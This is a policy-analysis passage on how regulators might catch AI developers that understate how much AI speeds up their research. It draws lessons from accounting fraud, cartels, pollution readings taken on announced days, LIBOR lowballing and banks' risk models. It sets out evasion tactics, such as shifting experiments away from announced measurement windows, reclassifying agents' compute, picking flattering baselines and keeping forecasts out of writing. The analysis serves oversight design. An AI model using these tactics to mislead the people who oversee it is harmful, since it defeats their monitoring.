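Dyck and colleagues' best estimate of the share caught is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. It combines the first two rows, which cover the misconduct that new auditors were most likely to find. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that was later caught. Dividing that by 33% suggests that about 10% were committing fraud, whether or not it was caught.

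The second assumption is almost certainly too strong. If the scrutiny exposed only two-thirds of the frauds at former Andersen clients, the normal detection probability would be 22%. Dyck and colleagues therefore treat their figure as an upper bound, but this bound depends on the first assumption. If Andersen's clients had been 50% more likely to commit fraud than other auditors' clients, the detection probability would be 50%. The researchers compared the two groups on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse.

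Between 2004 and 2006, the two groups' discovery rates did not differ significantly. If the scrutiny had only brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway, the other companies should have had more old frauds left to surface in those years, and so a higher discovery rate.

The estimate is still fairly rough. The 29% in the first row seems to rest on only seven cases among former Andersen clients, and it would have been 41% with five cases. A 2014 draft of the study concluded that only a quarter of frauds came to light and that one large company in seven was committing fraud.

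The SEC's enforcement record gives a cruder estimate. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, counted 585 federal enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002, equal to 40% of the number of companies that restated their accounts. They call this estimate very rough and say that no solid figure exists. A company that restates has already revealed its error, so we can learn little from the ratio about errors that stayed hidden.

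### Cartels that nobody finds

Companies that secretly fix prices also appear in the records only if they are caught. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that federal authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of indicting a given price-fixing cartel in any year. They inferred this from how long prosecuted cartels lasted, using a statistical model of how cartels begin and end.

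A textbook chapter, also called *Price Fixing*, gives a simple version of the reasoning. Prosecuted cartels were about seven years old on average when the authorities caught them. If the chance of being caught is the same every year, that implies a chance of about one in seven, or roughly 15%, each year.

This yearly figure is not directly comparable with the 33% for accounting fraud, which is the share of frauds that ever come to light. At 15% a year, a cartel has about a 4% chance of being caught within a single quarter, a 28% chance within two years and a 68% chance within seven. A developer that understated its speedup once, to get past one threshold, would be more like a short-lived cartel.

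Bryant and Eckard's figure is an upper bound because many cartels end without a prosecution. Suppose a cartel has a 7% chance of being indicted each year and a 7% chance of breaking up by itself. The cartels that prosecutors catch will be about seven years old on average, because any that lasted longer had to escape both risks. Dividing one by that average age would give a 14% annual chance of indictment, twice the true chance.

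A worse problem is that the ages of prosecuted cartels can't show how many other cartels exist. Suppose that half of all active cartels leave evidence and face a 15% chance of indictment each year, while the other half leave none and face no risk. Prosecutors will catch only cartels that leave evidence, and the ages of those cartels will again suggest 15%, although the average across all active cartels is 7.5%. A developer that keeps its forecasts out of writing is likewise trying to leave no evidence.

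The American Antitrust Institute (AAI 2014) told the US Sentencing Commission that the authorities probably catch and convict no more than 25% of cartels. The institute was arguing for heavier penalties, and a low detection rate supports that argument.

According to the textbook chapter, most cartel prosecutions begin because someone turns the cartel in, and the first member to do so can generally avoid jail. Each company therefore has to worry that another will confess first. An AI developer that misreports alone has no partner to worry about, but its own staff could turn it in. *Detecting Cartels* (2005) describes an Archer Daniels Midland employee who took part in a price-fixing conspiracy, came forward in exchange for immunity and helped the FBI film the meetings. In another case, the chemical company Clariant bought a business from Hoechst, found evidence of a cartel in it and told the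 authorities. A company that bought an AI developer might likewise find an old forecast that contradicted the developer's reports.

### What a caught company loses

Even a small fine might deter misreporting if customers and investors also punished the company, since the sanction F includes their response. Karpoff and colleagues measured both fines and share-price losses. Regulators had fined only 47 of the 585 companies in their sample, and the median fine was $890,000. But when the misconduct became public, share prices fell by an average of 38% at the 384 companies with enough data, for a combined loss of about $153 billion.

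Karpoff and colleagues divided this loss into three parts. Fines and settlements of shareholder lawsuits accounted for 8.8%. Another 24.5% was what they call the readjustment effect, the fall that correcting the accounts would have caused even if nobody had punished the company. They attributed the remaining 66.6% to lost reputation, which leads customers, suppliers and lenders to offer the company worse terms in future. For each dollar of inflated value, a company lost that dollar, plus $0.36 from legal penalties and $2.71 from lost reputation.

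The reputation figure is the loss left after subtracting the other two parts, so it also includes legal fees, managers' time, the cost of new controls, and the effect of any bad news about the business that corrected accounts would not have shown. Karpoff and colleagues calculate that reputation would still make up more than half of the loss even if unreported defence costs had equalled all the fines and settlements. Their sample leaves out investigations that the SEC dropped, which were probably milder cases.

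*Understanding the Real Impact of Securities Litigation on Corporate Reputation* (Mays Business School, 2025), a summary of later research, urges researchers to measure reputation more directly where they can. It attributes reputational damage to the misconduct, not to the lawsuit that follows. *Corporate Fraud and the Value of Reputations in the Product Market* (CFA Institute, 2014) summarizes a study that looked at customers directly. The study found that after frauds became public, companies' revenues fell and their selling costs rose, causing a loss much larger than the direct fines. This supports Karpoff and colleagues' main conclusion, though not their exact percentages.

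These losses fall on shareholders, and the managers who approved the false accounts may still gain overall. *Does Financial Reporting Misconduct Pay Even When Discovered*, an earlier draft of a study of severe cases, compared what top managers gained from the misconduct with what they lost when it was discovered. About 26% gained overall. The share was 32% in the sample of restatements but under 3% in the sample of SEC enforcement actions. If only a quarter of frauds were discovered, 55% of the managers could have expected to gain. In the published version, *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?* (Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal), the overall share rose to 33%. An executive deciding whether to sign a false speedup report might make the same comparison, and a large loss for the company would not necessarily deter him.

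### When the hidden news is good

A developer that hides a high speedup may be worth more than investors believed, whereas a company that inflates its profits is worth less, so the readjustment effect would be reversed. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has publicly reported a speedup of 1.5×, and proof of a 2.5× speedup makes investors value its business 5% more highly, a gain of $25 billion. If they also expect a $5 billion fine and $5 billion in lost business, its market value still rises by $15 billion. The shareholders would have little reason to dismiss the executives who signed the report.

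The share price would rise less if investors already suspected the truth or feared that the government would now order a pause. Investors who had sold their shares too cheaply because of the false figure might also sue. But if the developer had filed the figure confidentially, as ARI proposes, those investors would not have relied on it.

Customers would probably be less forgiving if the lie had harmed them. Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2024) found in *Hacking Corporate Reputations* that companies lost customers and brand value after data breaches, which can expose customers' information. By contrast, Karpoff and colleagues note that reputational losses are not important for environmental violations, and cite the explanation that the victims do not do business with the polluter. Understating a speedup also mostly harms people who are not the developer's customers, because it deprives the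 government and the public of a warning. Customers who found out about the lie would learn only that the developer's next model might arrive sooner.

A developer may suffer a reputational loss anyway. Karpoff and colleagues found that companies with research and development spending lost more of their value to reputational damage than other companies did, although the result was only weakly significant. They suggest that such companies depend more on promises that are hard to write into a contract. A hospital that trusts a developer with patient data might wonder what else the developer has lied about. Some researchers might leave a company that had misled the government about a danger they took seriously. The government, as a potential customer, could also take its business elsewhere.

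Even then, the loss might not last. Akey and colleagues found that companies repaired their reputations after breaches by spending more on charity, political contributions, wages and information technology. It would be a mistake to apply the accounting cases' ratio of 7.5 dollars of lost reputation per dollar of legal penalty to AI developers, because the people deceived in those cases were often the ones who decided whether to keep dealing with the company.

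### Pollution on unmonitored days

Companies can also avoid detection by behaving well only when someone is measuring. American air-quality rules gave polluters a chance to do this. To save money, many monitoring sites measured fine particles only once every six days, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the dates a year in advance.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of daily satellite data to check the air around sites that measured pollution only one day in six. Particle pollution averaged 1.6% lower on monitored days than on other days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution had been close to the legal limit, and was almost zero when the same county's air had recently been good. The weather does not follow a six-day cycle, and Zou found no such gap at sites that measured pollution every day. The gap also disappeared after a site's monitor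 was retired.

Local governments may have helped. The EPA judges whole counties by these readings, and a county that breaks the limit can lose highway funding and face stricter rules for its factories. On monitored days, officials across 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10% more likely to issue a warning asking residents to pollute less. The gaps also tended to be large where wood-product manufacturers were concentrated. These plants often run below full capacity, so cutting production for a day may be easy.

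Whoever controls an air pollution monitor can tamper with it or switch it off. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) found that reported levels of coarse particles in China rose by 35% as soon as the government automated its monitors. If the automated readings were correct, the earlier ones had been about a quarter too low. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 American monitors for suspiciously timed shutdowns and found clusters of monitors with such shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas.

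A developer would have similar opportunities if it knew when and how a regulator would measure its research. If an examiner recorded the share of compute going to autonomous AI research during the last week of each quarter, the developer could run those experiments in the other twelve weeks and still report the examiner's figure truthfully. Measuring on unannounced dates or keeping continuous logs would make this harder. According to EPA figures from 1993, measuring daily instead of every sixth day would have roughly doubled a site's annual cost, from about $21,000 to $41,000.

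Zou could find the gap only because a satellite passed overhead every day, whether or not the monitor was on. Speedup reports have no equivalent. If developers slowed their automated research during an inspection, a regulator that saw only the results would conclude that everyone was complying.

### Why a third is probably too high for speedup reports

If regulators caught a third of understatements, the break-even fine for a $2 billion gain would be $6 billion, compared with $40 billion if they caught 5%. Understated speedups may be caught less often than accounting fraud, which is unusually easy to find. Listed companies must have their accounts audited every year, and an auditor can compare the ledger with bank statements and customers' invoices. Bankruptcy can also expose invented profits, because they provide no cash to pay bills. In Karpoff and colleagues' sample, 34% of companies filed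 for bankruptcy during the study period. A developer that hides a high speedup is unlikely to run out of money as a result, because it is hiding a success.

Accounting fraud also attracts private investigators. Dyck and colleagues describe specialist lawyers who file suits after any large fall in a share price and then search the company's reports for false statements. These lawyers seem to find less where the potential payoff is smaller. For frauds alleged in shareholder lawsuits, the estimated detection probability was 47% at large companies and 29% at smaller ones. The lawyers could not read a confidential speedup report, and exposing an understated speedup might raise the share price.

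The 33% also doesn't account for the difficulty of proving intent. The fraud cases in the study ended in settlements, so no court established that the companies had lied on purpose. If a regulator found a third of all understatements but could prove in only a third of those that the developer knew its figure was false, p would be 11% and the break-even fine would be $18 billion.

A regulator of AI developers would have only a handful of companies to watch, so it could examine each far more closely than the SEC can examine thousands. This advantage might raise p above the 5% in the earlier examples, but studies of accounts or cartels cannot show by how much.

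## What happened when banks reported estimates only they could make

Banks have had to report figures that, like a research speedup, existed only as estimates. In two well-documented cases they gained by reporting low estimates, in one case of the interest rate at which they could borrow and in the other of how much money they might lose.

### LIBOR and the fear of looking weak

The London Inter-bank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was an interest rate, set by banks, that lenders and traders around the world used as a reference. A company might borrow at LIBOR plus 2%, so that its payments rose and fell with banks' borrowing costs. Contracts worth well over $300 trillion used the rate, according to *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), a UK Supreme Court ruling on two traders' convictions.

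Every working day, a trade association asked each bank on a panel at what rate it could borrow from other banks just before 11 a.m. The US dollar panel had 16 banks. The association's agent discarded the four highest and four lowest answers and published the average of the other eight. It did this for each currency and for loans lasting from overnight to a year.

The question was hypothetical. A bank usually hadn't sought a loan of exactly that kind that morning, so an employee had to estimate what other banks would have charged. He could consult the bank's recent loans, prices in related markets and brokers' predictions. During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, there was little lending to go by, so the question seldom had an answer anyone could verify.

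The crisis also gave banks the strongest reason to understate the rate. A bank that admitted to paying more than its competitors looked as if it was in financial trouble, so some banks submitted rates below what they expected to pay, a practice bankers called lowballing.

Although outsiders couldn't see the estimate behind a bank's LIBOR submission, they could compare the submission with prices that should have moved with that estimate. If investors were charging more to insure a bank's debt against default, but its submission stayed level with those of healthier banks, the submission was probably too low. Such comparisons made journalists suspicious in 2008, but couldn't prove that a particular bank had lied, since the price of insurance and the price of a loan can differ for innocent reasons.

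Traders at some banks also asked colleagues to raise or lower submissions to make their own contracts more profitable. The UK Supreme Court notes that this was harder to detect, because a trader might want a higher rate one day and a lower one the next. In one case from 2005, a Deutsche Bank employee submitted 4.295% instead of the 4.29% he had planned. The other seven submissions that counted were all 4.29%, so the published rate rose by about 0.0006 percentage points. On the $15 billion of contracts the trader mentioned, the increase was worth about $8,000 for the month. The employee later testified that he kept such changes small so they wouldn't be obvious.

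American and British regulators began investigating around 2008, and Britain's Serious Fraud Office opened criminal investigations in 2012. Deutsche Bank did not agree to pay its $2.5 billion until 2015, according to JD Supra. At a discount rate of 10%, a seven-year delay roughly halves a fine's deterrent effect.

Law Journal Newsletters (2022) puts the fines and penalties from the US Justice Department's efforts at about $8.5 billion. Nobody can easily say whether that exceeded what the banks gained. A bank that understated its borrowing costs in 2008 may have kept its lenders from panicking, and for a weak bank that could have been worth more than any fine.

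### When is an estimate false?

Deutsche Bank settled, so it never contested in court whether its submissions were false, but two of its former traders, Matthew Connolly and Gavin Black, did. A jury convicted them in 2018 of getting colleagues to submit false rates. A federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, reversed the convictions in *USA v. Connolly* (2022).

The court relied on the wording of the question, which asked for the rate at which a bank "could" borrow. If Deutsche Bank could have requested, received and accepted a loan at the submitted rate, the submission was true, whatever the motive. Three former colleagues testified that they had known the practice was wrong, but none testified that the bank could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted.

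Prosecutors had argued that the bank had one true rate each day, which a spreadsheet calculated and the employees then falsified. But the employees also adjusted the spreadsheet by hand on days when no trader had made a request. The bank could also borrow different amounts at different rates, and the instructions didn't specify which to report. NYU's *Second Circuit Reverses LIBOR Convictions* notes that prosecutors had earlier used one of the same theories to obtain $775 million in criminal penalties from Deutsche Bank. A bank with a business to protect may pay a fine that prosecutors could not have won at trial.

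The reversal was controversial. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Second Circuit Was Wrong in Reversing Ex-Deutsche Bank Traders’ Libor Convictions* (2022) calls the LIBOR evidence some of the most compelling ever to come from an investigation of major banks, and says that some defendants called themselves crooks.

The UK Supreme Court also quashed two convictions, those of Tom Hayes and Carlo Palombo, but on much narrower grounds. In English law, a bank that submits a rate is stating its opinion, and the statement is false if the bank doesn't hold that opinion, even if the rate is within a reasonable range. The trial judges told the juries that a submission could not be honest if the submitter had considered commercial advantage at all. This was an error because the juries should have decided for themselves what the submitter believed. According to the court's summary, there was "ample evidence"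 on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes.

The British judges thought the American test was practically impossible to satisfy when a bank had submitted too low a rate and there were no real loans to compare it with. The English test is easier to satisfy, but the Serious Fraud Office still struggled with it. Of the 20 people it prosecuted, 11 were acquitted. Two of the nine convictions, those of Hayes and Palombo, have since been overturned, and the office decided against retrying the two men, according to IFR. Mishcon de Reya's *Criminal proceedings/matters concluded* (2025) reports that five more convictions may be unsafe.

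Both rulings concerned traders' requests, not lowballing, but the reasoning would apply to any estimate. If the law only requires a developer to report "the speedup", the developer that believes its speedup is 2.5× and reports 1.5× can argue, as Connolly and Black did, that 1.5× is an acceptable answer. If the law requires the developer's own best estimate, the report is false because the developer doesn't believe it. The American court relied so heavily on the wording of the question that requiring a best estimate might well matter there too.

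The definition also needs to be precise. The judge at the American trial told the jury that prosecutors had to show that the submission was not a proper answer under any reasonable reading of the instructions. A developer could exploit disagreements over what to count, such as whether running more AI agents is a speedup or just a purchase of more computing power. If a law required research staff to record an estimate before management chose the figure, it should also require management to explain any change. Otherwise staff would say that they always adjusted the recorded estimate, and the record could fail as evidence, as Deutsche Bank's spreadsheet did.

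A 2012 British law made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly give a false or misleading statement for use in a benchmark. It would be useful for a speedup law to cover recklessness too, because it could then apply to an executive who signed the report after deliberately avoiding finding out what the research staff thought. But this might also increase the number of honest developers penalized by mistake, which would weaken deterrence.

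### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank must fund part of its business with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders bear the first losses if loans go bad. Riskier loans require more capital. International rules from the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, have let large banks estimate much of this risk with their own models. A bank that reports lower risk can therefore hold less capital, which is most valuable to a bank that is already short of it.

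Several banks often share one large loan, so each must estimate the chance that the same borrower will default. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared these estimates and found that banks with less capital reported lower risks. Their draft, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), covers 15 banks and almost 15,000 loans or credit lines between 2010 and 2013, and compares each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan. Across whole portfolios, the estimated chance of default differed by up to one percentage point between banks with low and high capital. For a typical loan, a difference that large could change risk-weighted assets, which regulators use to calculate required capital, by 33%.

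Plosser and Santos doubt that the weaker banks were simply more optimistic, because the pattern remained when they allowed for lasting differences between banks. The pattern was also stronger for loans to private companies, where a bank has more discretion. And weaker banks' estimates explained the interest rates on their loans less well, which suggests that the estimates left out some of what the banks knew.

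Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found a less uniform pattern. The nine large American banks they studied often disagreed about a borrower's chance of default, but only a few gave estimates that were systematically high or low.

Comparing banks with each other also can't reveal an understatement they all share. That requires comparing their estimates with what happened to the loans, as Behn, Haselmann and Vig did in Germany in research published in 2022. According to Plosser and Santos's summary of an earlier version, banks reported lower chances of default for loans whose capital requirement depended on the banks' own models than for loans under standard rules, but the loans under the banks' models defaulted at a higher rate.

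A bank may be able to report a low risk figure without falsifying anything. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* that reported risk depends on choices such as how much past data to use, and that banks with little capital chose less conservative methods. METR's estimate for Anthropic also depended on the choice of analysis. A developer could choose the method that gave the lowest figure and still describe that method accurately.

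### Checking forecasts against losses

Regulators can check a bank's estimates fairly quickly for the stocks, bonds and other assets it trades. Each day the bank reports its value-at-risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. In a procedure called backtesting, the regulator compares this forecast with the actual result and counts an "exception" whenever the loss was larger. Over 250 trading days, or about a year, an accurate model should produce two or three exceptions.

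Under the Basel Committee's 1996 rules, a bank calculated its capital requirement by multiplying its ten-day value-at-risk by at least three. Too many exceptions raised the multiplier. The table shows how likely a bank would be to reach each zone if daily losses were independent and normally distributed.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Honest bank | Bank that understates by 12% | Bank that understates by 30% |
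|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 (green) | 3 | 89% | 44% | 0.3% |
| 5–9 (yellow) | Between 3 and 4 | 11% | 53% | 16% |
| 10 or more (red) | 4 | 0.03% | 3% | 84% |

The test is good at catching large understatements but less reliable at catching small ones. A bank that understates by only 12% doubles its expected number of exceptions but still has a 44% chance of avoiding a penalty. An honest bank has an 11% chance of being penalized.

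The multiplier is a weak punishment, though. A bank that understates its risk by 30% and gets the top multiplier must hold capital of 2.8 times its true value-at-risk (4 × 0.7), less than the three times an honest bank must hold, unless the regulator also makes it fix its model. It also keeps what it saved before detection. Most of the deterrent must therefore come from the extra scrutiny and compliance costs outside the green zone.

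Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, examined whether banks take advantage of this. They collected 497 quarterly observations of exceptions at 16 large banks in Europe, the United States and Canada between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the 0.63 that accurate models would produce, but the average was only 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 during it.

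Many of the exceptions in the crisis could have occurred because markets moved more than anyone's model predicted. So Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter, and each bank with its own average. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had about 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. A riskier portfolio should not cause more exceptions, because an honest bank would report a higher value-at-risk and its losses would still exceed it one day in a hundred.

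They also compared banks on either side of the border between the green and yellow zones. Banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just inside the green one. Begley and colleagues explain that a bank in the yellow zone has already incurred much of the penalty for being there, so it has less to lose from further understatement. Stigler's marginal deterrence was meant to solve this problem. Banks just inside the yellow zone may also have had worse models, although it seems unlikely that models become so much worse exactly at the border.

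Exceptions don't show how much money the understatement saved. The average capital requirement for the sample's trading risk in 2008 was about $1.7 billion, so understating the risk by 12% would have saved a bank roughly $200 million of capital. The relationship between low capital and exceptions was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress. A bank could avoid raising capital when investors were unwilling to provide it, and accept a higher requirement later, when capital might be cheaper. A developer in a close race might likewise accept a later penalty to gain a few months. If it believed that the next six months would decide the race, a penalty two years later would do little to deter it.

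### Could later events test a speedup report?

Backtesting works because the bank's actual loss is known the next day. An AI developer can't check a speedup estimate this way, because even with better data and new methods a year later, it would still be estimating how fast the research would have gone without AI.

A regulator could instead test a related forecast. Each quarter, the developer might name a score on a fixed set of tests that its best internal model has only a 10% chance of exceeding three months later. A developer that wanted to hide how fast it expected its research to go would name too low a score, and its models would exceed it more than 10% of the time.

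This test would be slow because it would produce only four results a year, compared with 250 for a bank. Suppose the regulator investigates any developer whose models exceed the forecast at least four times in three years. If the quarters were independent, an honest developer would have about a 3% chance of being investigated. If a developer set its forecasts so low that its models had a 30% chance of exceeding each one, its chance of being investigated would be 51%. That detection rate is respectable, but detection could take three years, and the developer might need to mislead the regulator for only six months.

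Forecasting several measures would give more results, though not many more if the measures rise together. The developer also has more control over the outcome than a bank has over the markets. It could keep its best model out of the tests, or delay finishing that model until after the quarter.

Even perfect backtesting would check only the developer's forecast of its progress. A developer could honestly predict very fast progress, meet the prediction every quarter and still falsely credit most of that progress to extra computing power. Backtesting would not reveal that the developer had understated AI's share.

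Begley and colleagues could detect understatement partly because they could compare 16 banks, some short of capital and others not, over 12 years. They did not have to prove that a particular bank had lied in a particular quarter. With only five developers and a few years of reports, a regulator could hardly tell a dishonest developer from an honest one surprised by AI progress.

### A floor under the estimate

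Bank regulators have also limited how far a bank's own estimates can lower its capital requirement. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an output floor of 72.5%. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models and once with a formula that is the same for every bank. The figure it uses for its capital requirement can't be lower than 72.5% of the formula's result. If the formula gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion.

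Adoption has been gradual and uneven. Under the schedule the European Union adopted in 2024, the floor rises from 55% in 2026 to 72.5% in 2030. Britain postponed its version to January 2027. American regulators proposed a floor in 2023 but did not finalize it.

The floor removes the gain from understating risk beyond a certain point, without an audit, a fine or proof of intent. A bank can still understate its risk down to that point. The floor also makes a bank with unusually safe loans hold more capital than it needs, which gives the bank less reason to choose safe loans.

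A floor for speedup reports would need its own standard formula. It could be based on the share of computing power that AI agents use for research, which ARI wants developers to report. Suppose the formula gave 2× for the developer that believes its speedup is 2.5×. With a floor of 72.5% of that result, the government would treat any report below 1.45× as 1.45×. If each 1× of understatement is worth $2 billion, the developer's maximum gain would fall from $3 billion to $2.1 billion. At a detection probability of 5%, the break-even fine would fall from $60 billion to $42 billion.

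That is still an enormous fine, and the floor would be useless against a developer trying to stay below a threshold of 2×. The government could raise the floor, but the formula would probably be crude. Two developers might give the same share of their computing power to AI agents and get very different speedups, so a high floor would burden the one whose agents were less useful. Supervisors could build a standard formula for loans because they had decades of records showing which kinds of borrower default, but the closest thing to such a record for speedups is METR's eleven weeks at one company.

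## How well outsiders could detect an understated speedup

A regulator that thinks a reported speedup is too low still has to rule out an honest mistake. People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them with their own work.

### How wrong honest estimates can be

METR measured this in a randomized trial in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 programmers in the trial had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

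The programmers thought they were working at 1.25 times their usual speed, but their actual speed was about 0.84 times usual, so their estimate was too high by about half.

The AI tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the trial is evidence about people's judgment, not about productivity today. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for programmers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though either result could be due to chance. METR thought AI had probably made such programmers faster and could have helped much more with the people and tasks missing from the experiment. It is now redesigning the study. If METR struggles to measure the effect on individual programmers in a randomized trial, an examiner is unlikely to get a precise figure for a whole company, where no such trial is possible.

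People's answers also depend on the question. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in value of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had its earlier trial in mind.

This research gives a developer a respectable reason to report a low figure. Suppose its staff believe the speedup is 3×, and management assumes that they overestimate by as much as the programmers in the 2025 trial. Management would then correct the figure to 2×. Outsiders could not tell from the report whether management made this correction sincerely or used it as an excuse.

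### Figures that developers already publish

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research its model Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index rates work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without humans. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It led or collaborated on more than 90%. Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records, and had its own models rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that no standard method exists.

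The published index can't be converted into a speedup, because different speedups are consistent with it. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If everything else took half as long, it would go about 2.7 times as fast.

Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code is as good and concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with him. Even if he is right, the company's progress may not have doubled, since human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder.

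The company's direct estimates of its speedup are much lower than the code figure or the 12× from its staff polls. thezvi says the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document published with that model in September, put the speedup at 1.5× or more. According to Infobae, the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7×. All of these figures could be true, because they measure different things or cover different months. "At least 1.5×" would be true even if the speedup were 3×, so a regulator that wants a useful number has to ask for the developer's central estimate, not a lower bound.

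A developer can also change the reported speedup by changing the baseline. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) quotes the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is to compress "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". METR's comparison period, however, began in March 2024, and Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Epoch AI sees a faster trend from early 2024. If progress after that date was, say, 1.5 times as fast as before, a developer working at three times the older pace could report a speedup of two by using the newer baseline.

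The choice of baseline and measure may partly explain a disagreement over whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that in August the company said it did not believe it had. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought Anthropic had crossed it, after reading her colleagues' report and the company's policy.

OpenAI publishes different measures. In August 2026, its AI agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a human worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An hour of an agent's time need not be worth an hour of a researcher's, so this ratio doesn't establish a fourfold increase in labour. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI warns that its overall progress probably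 won't keep up with these measures, and it gives no figure for its speedup. An outsider comparing the two companies would have to compare a share of work at one with a ratio of working hours at the other.

### Measures that an examiner could check

Regulators may do better to ask for facts that a developer already records. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes current evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures to improve this evidence. They warn that companies could understate their automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest that independent organizations check the results or collect the data themselves.

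The table covers the five measures most relevant to a speedup. Chan and colleagues do not estimate how large an understatement each one could reveal, so the last column is this report's judgement.

| Measure | Who else holds the data | How a developer could make it look lower | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute used by internal AI agents | A cloud provider knows the total but usually not its purpose | Record agents' work as ordinary experiments | A report of about 1× from a developer that runs thousands of agents |
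| How researchers spend their time | The researchers, or an outside firm that runs the tracking software | Record checking AI's code as ordinary debugging | A claim that AI has barely changed the work |
| Staff estimates of the speedup | Everyone who answers the survey | Survey sceptical teams, or ask only about full automation | A severalfold gap, or a smaller one if the answers come from the people who prepared the report |
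| Compute as a share of research spending | Accountants, tax authorities and suppliers | Charge agents' compute to another department | Little about the size of the speedup |
| Number of researchers | Payroll firms and professional networking sites | Keep hiring | Probably nothing until AI can replace researchers outright |

Spending is the best-documented evidence, but it is a poor measure of research speed. If a developer spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on everything else in its research budget, compute's share is 80%. If it then doubles its compute spending to train a larger model, the share rises to 89%, even if AI does no more of the research than before. Chan and colleagues add that the share can also rise if chips become more expensive or the company wastes them.

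The share of compute going to AI agents is more informative, but the developer decides how to classify the work and when to run it. In August, OpenAI restricted research on Astra, its most capable model, for security reasons. Over the next week, the compute used for one kind of Astra training fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed compute went to other models. OpenAI was not hiding anything, but a developer that knew an inspection was coming could shift its compute just as quickly.

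Survey results depend heavily on the question asked. Chan and colleagues note that Anthropic once asked staff whether a model "could completely automate a junior ML researcher". Someone whose work goes twice as fast with AI can truthfully answer no. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* similarly criticized Anthropic's February risk report for an argument that left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

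Chan and colleagues would also ask researchers how much they expect AI tools to speed up AI progress over the next six months. This question may be the most useful for detecting lies. If the executive who signs the speedup report had answered 3× and the company reported 1.5×, an examiner would have evidence of what that executive believed, even though the average answer could be badly wrong.

Time records can show that researchers now spend half the week directing AI agents, but not whether they get 1.5 or 4 times as much done as before. The records also show little about how much research speeds up in the last stages of automation. If AI does 90% of research work instantly and people do the other 10% at their old pace, research goes 10 times as fast. If AI then takes over half of the remaining work, the speedup doubles to 20 times, but the automated share rises only from 90% to 95%. Chan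 and colleagues also point out that automating the last bottleneck could greatly accelerate progress while hardly changing such measures.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might protect commercial secrets by collecting some of this data as industry-wide totals. Totals would help a government track the overall pace of automation, but they would hide a single developer's false figure, so an examiner needs each company's records.

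### What outsiders can see for themselves

Anyone can plot benchmark scores over time once models are public, but the developer decides when to release them. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at the public models could reasonably have argued that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

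Even complete benchmark scores do not show what caused the progress. According to Rodriguez, METR doubted that more hiring, new data or a single breakthrough could explain why Anthropic's acceleration had lasted. If a developer whose pace had doubled attributed only 40% of the increase to AI, instead of METR's 80%, its calculated speedup would fall from about 1.7× to 1.25×, and outsiders could not use public charts to disprove the lower figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development.

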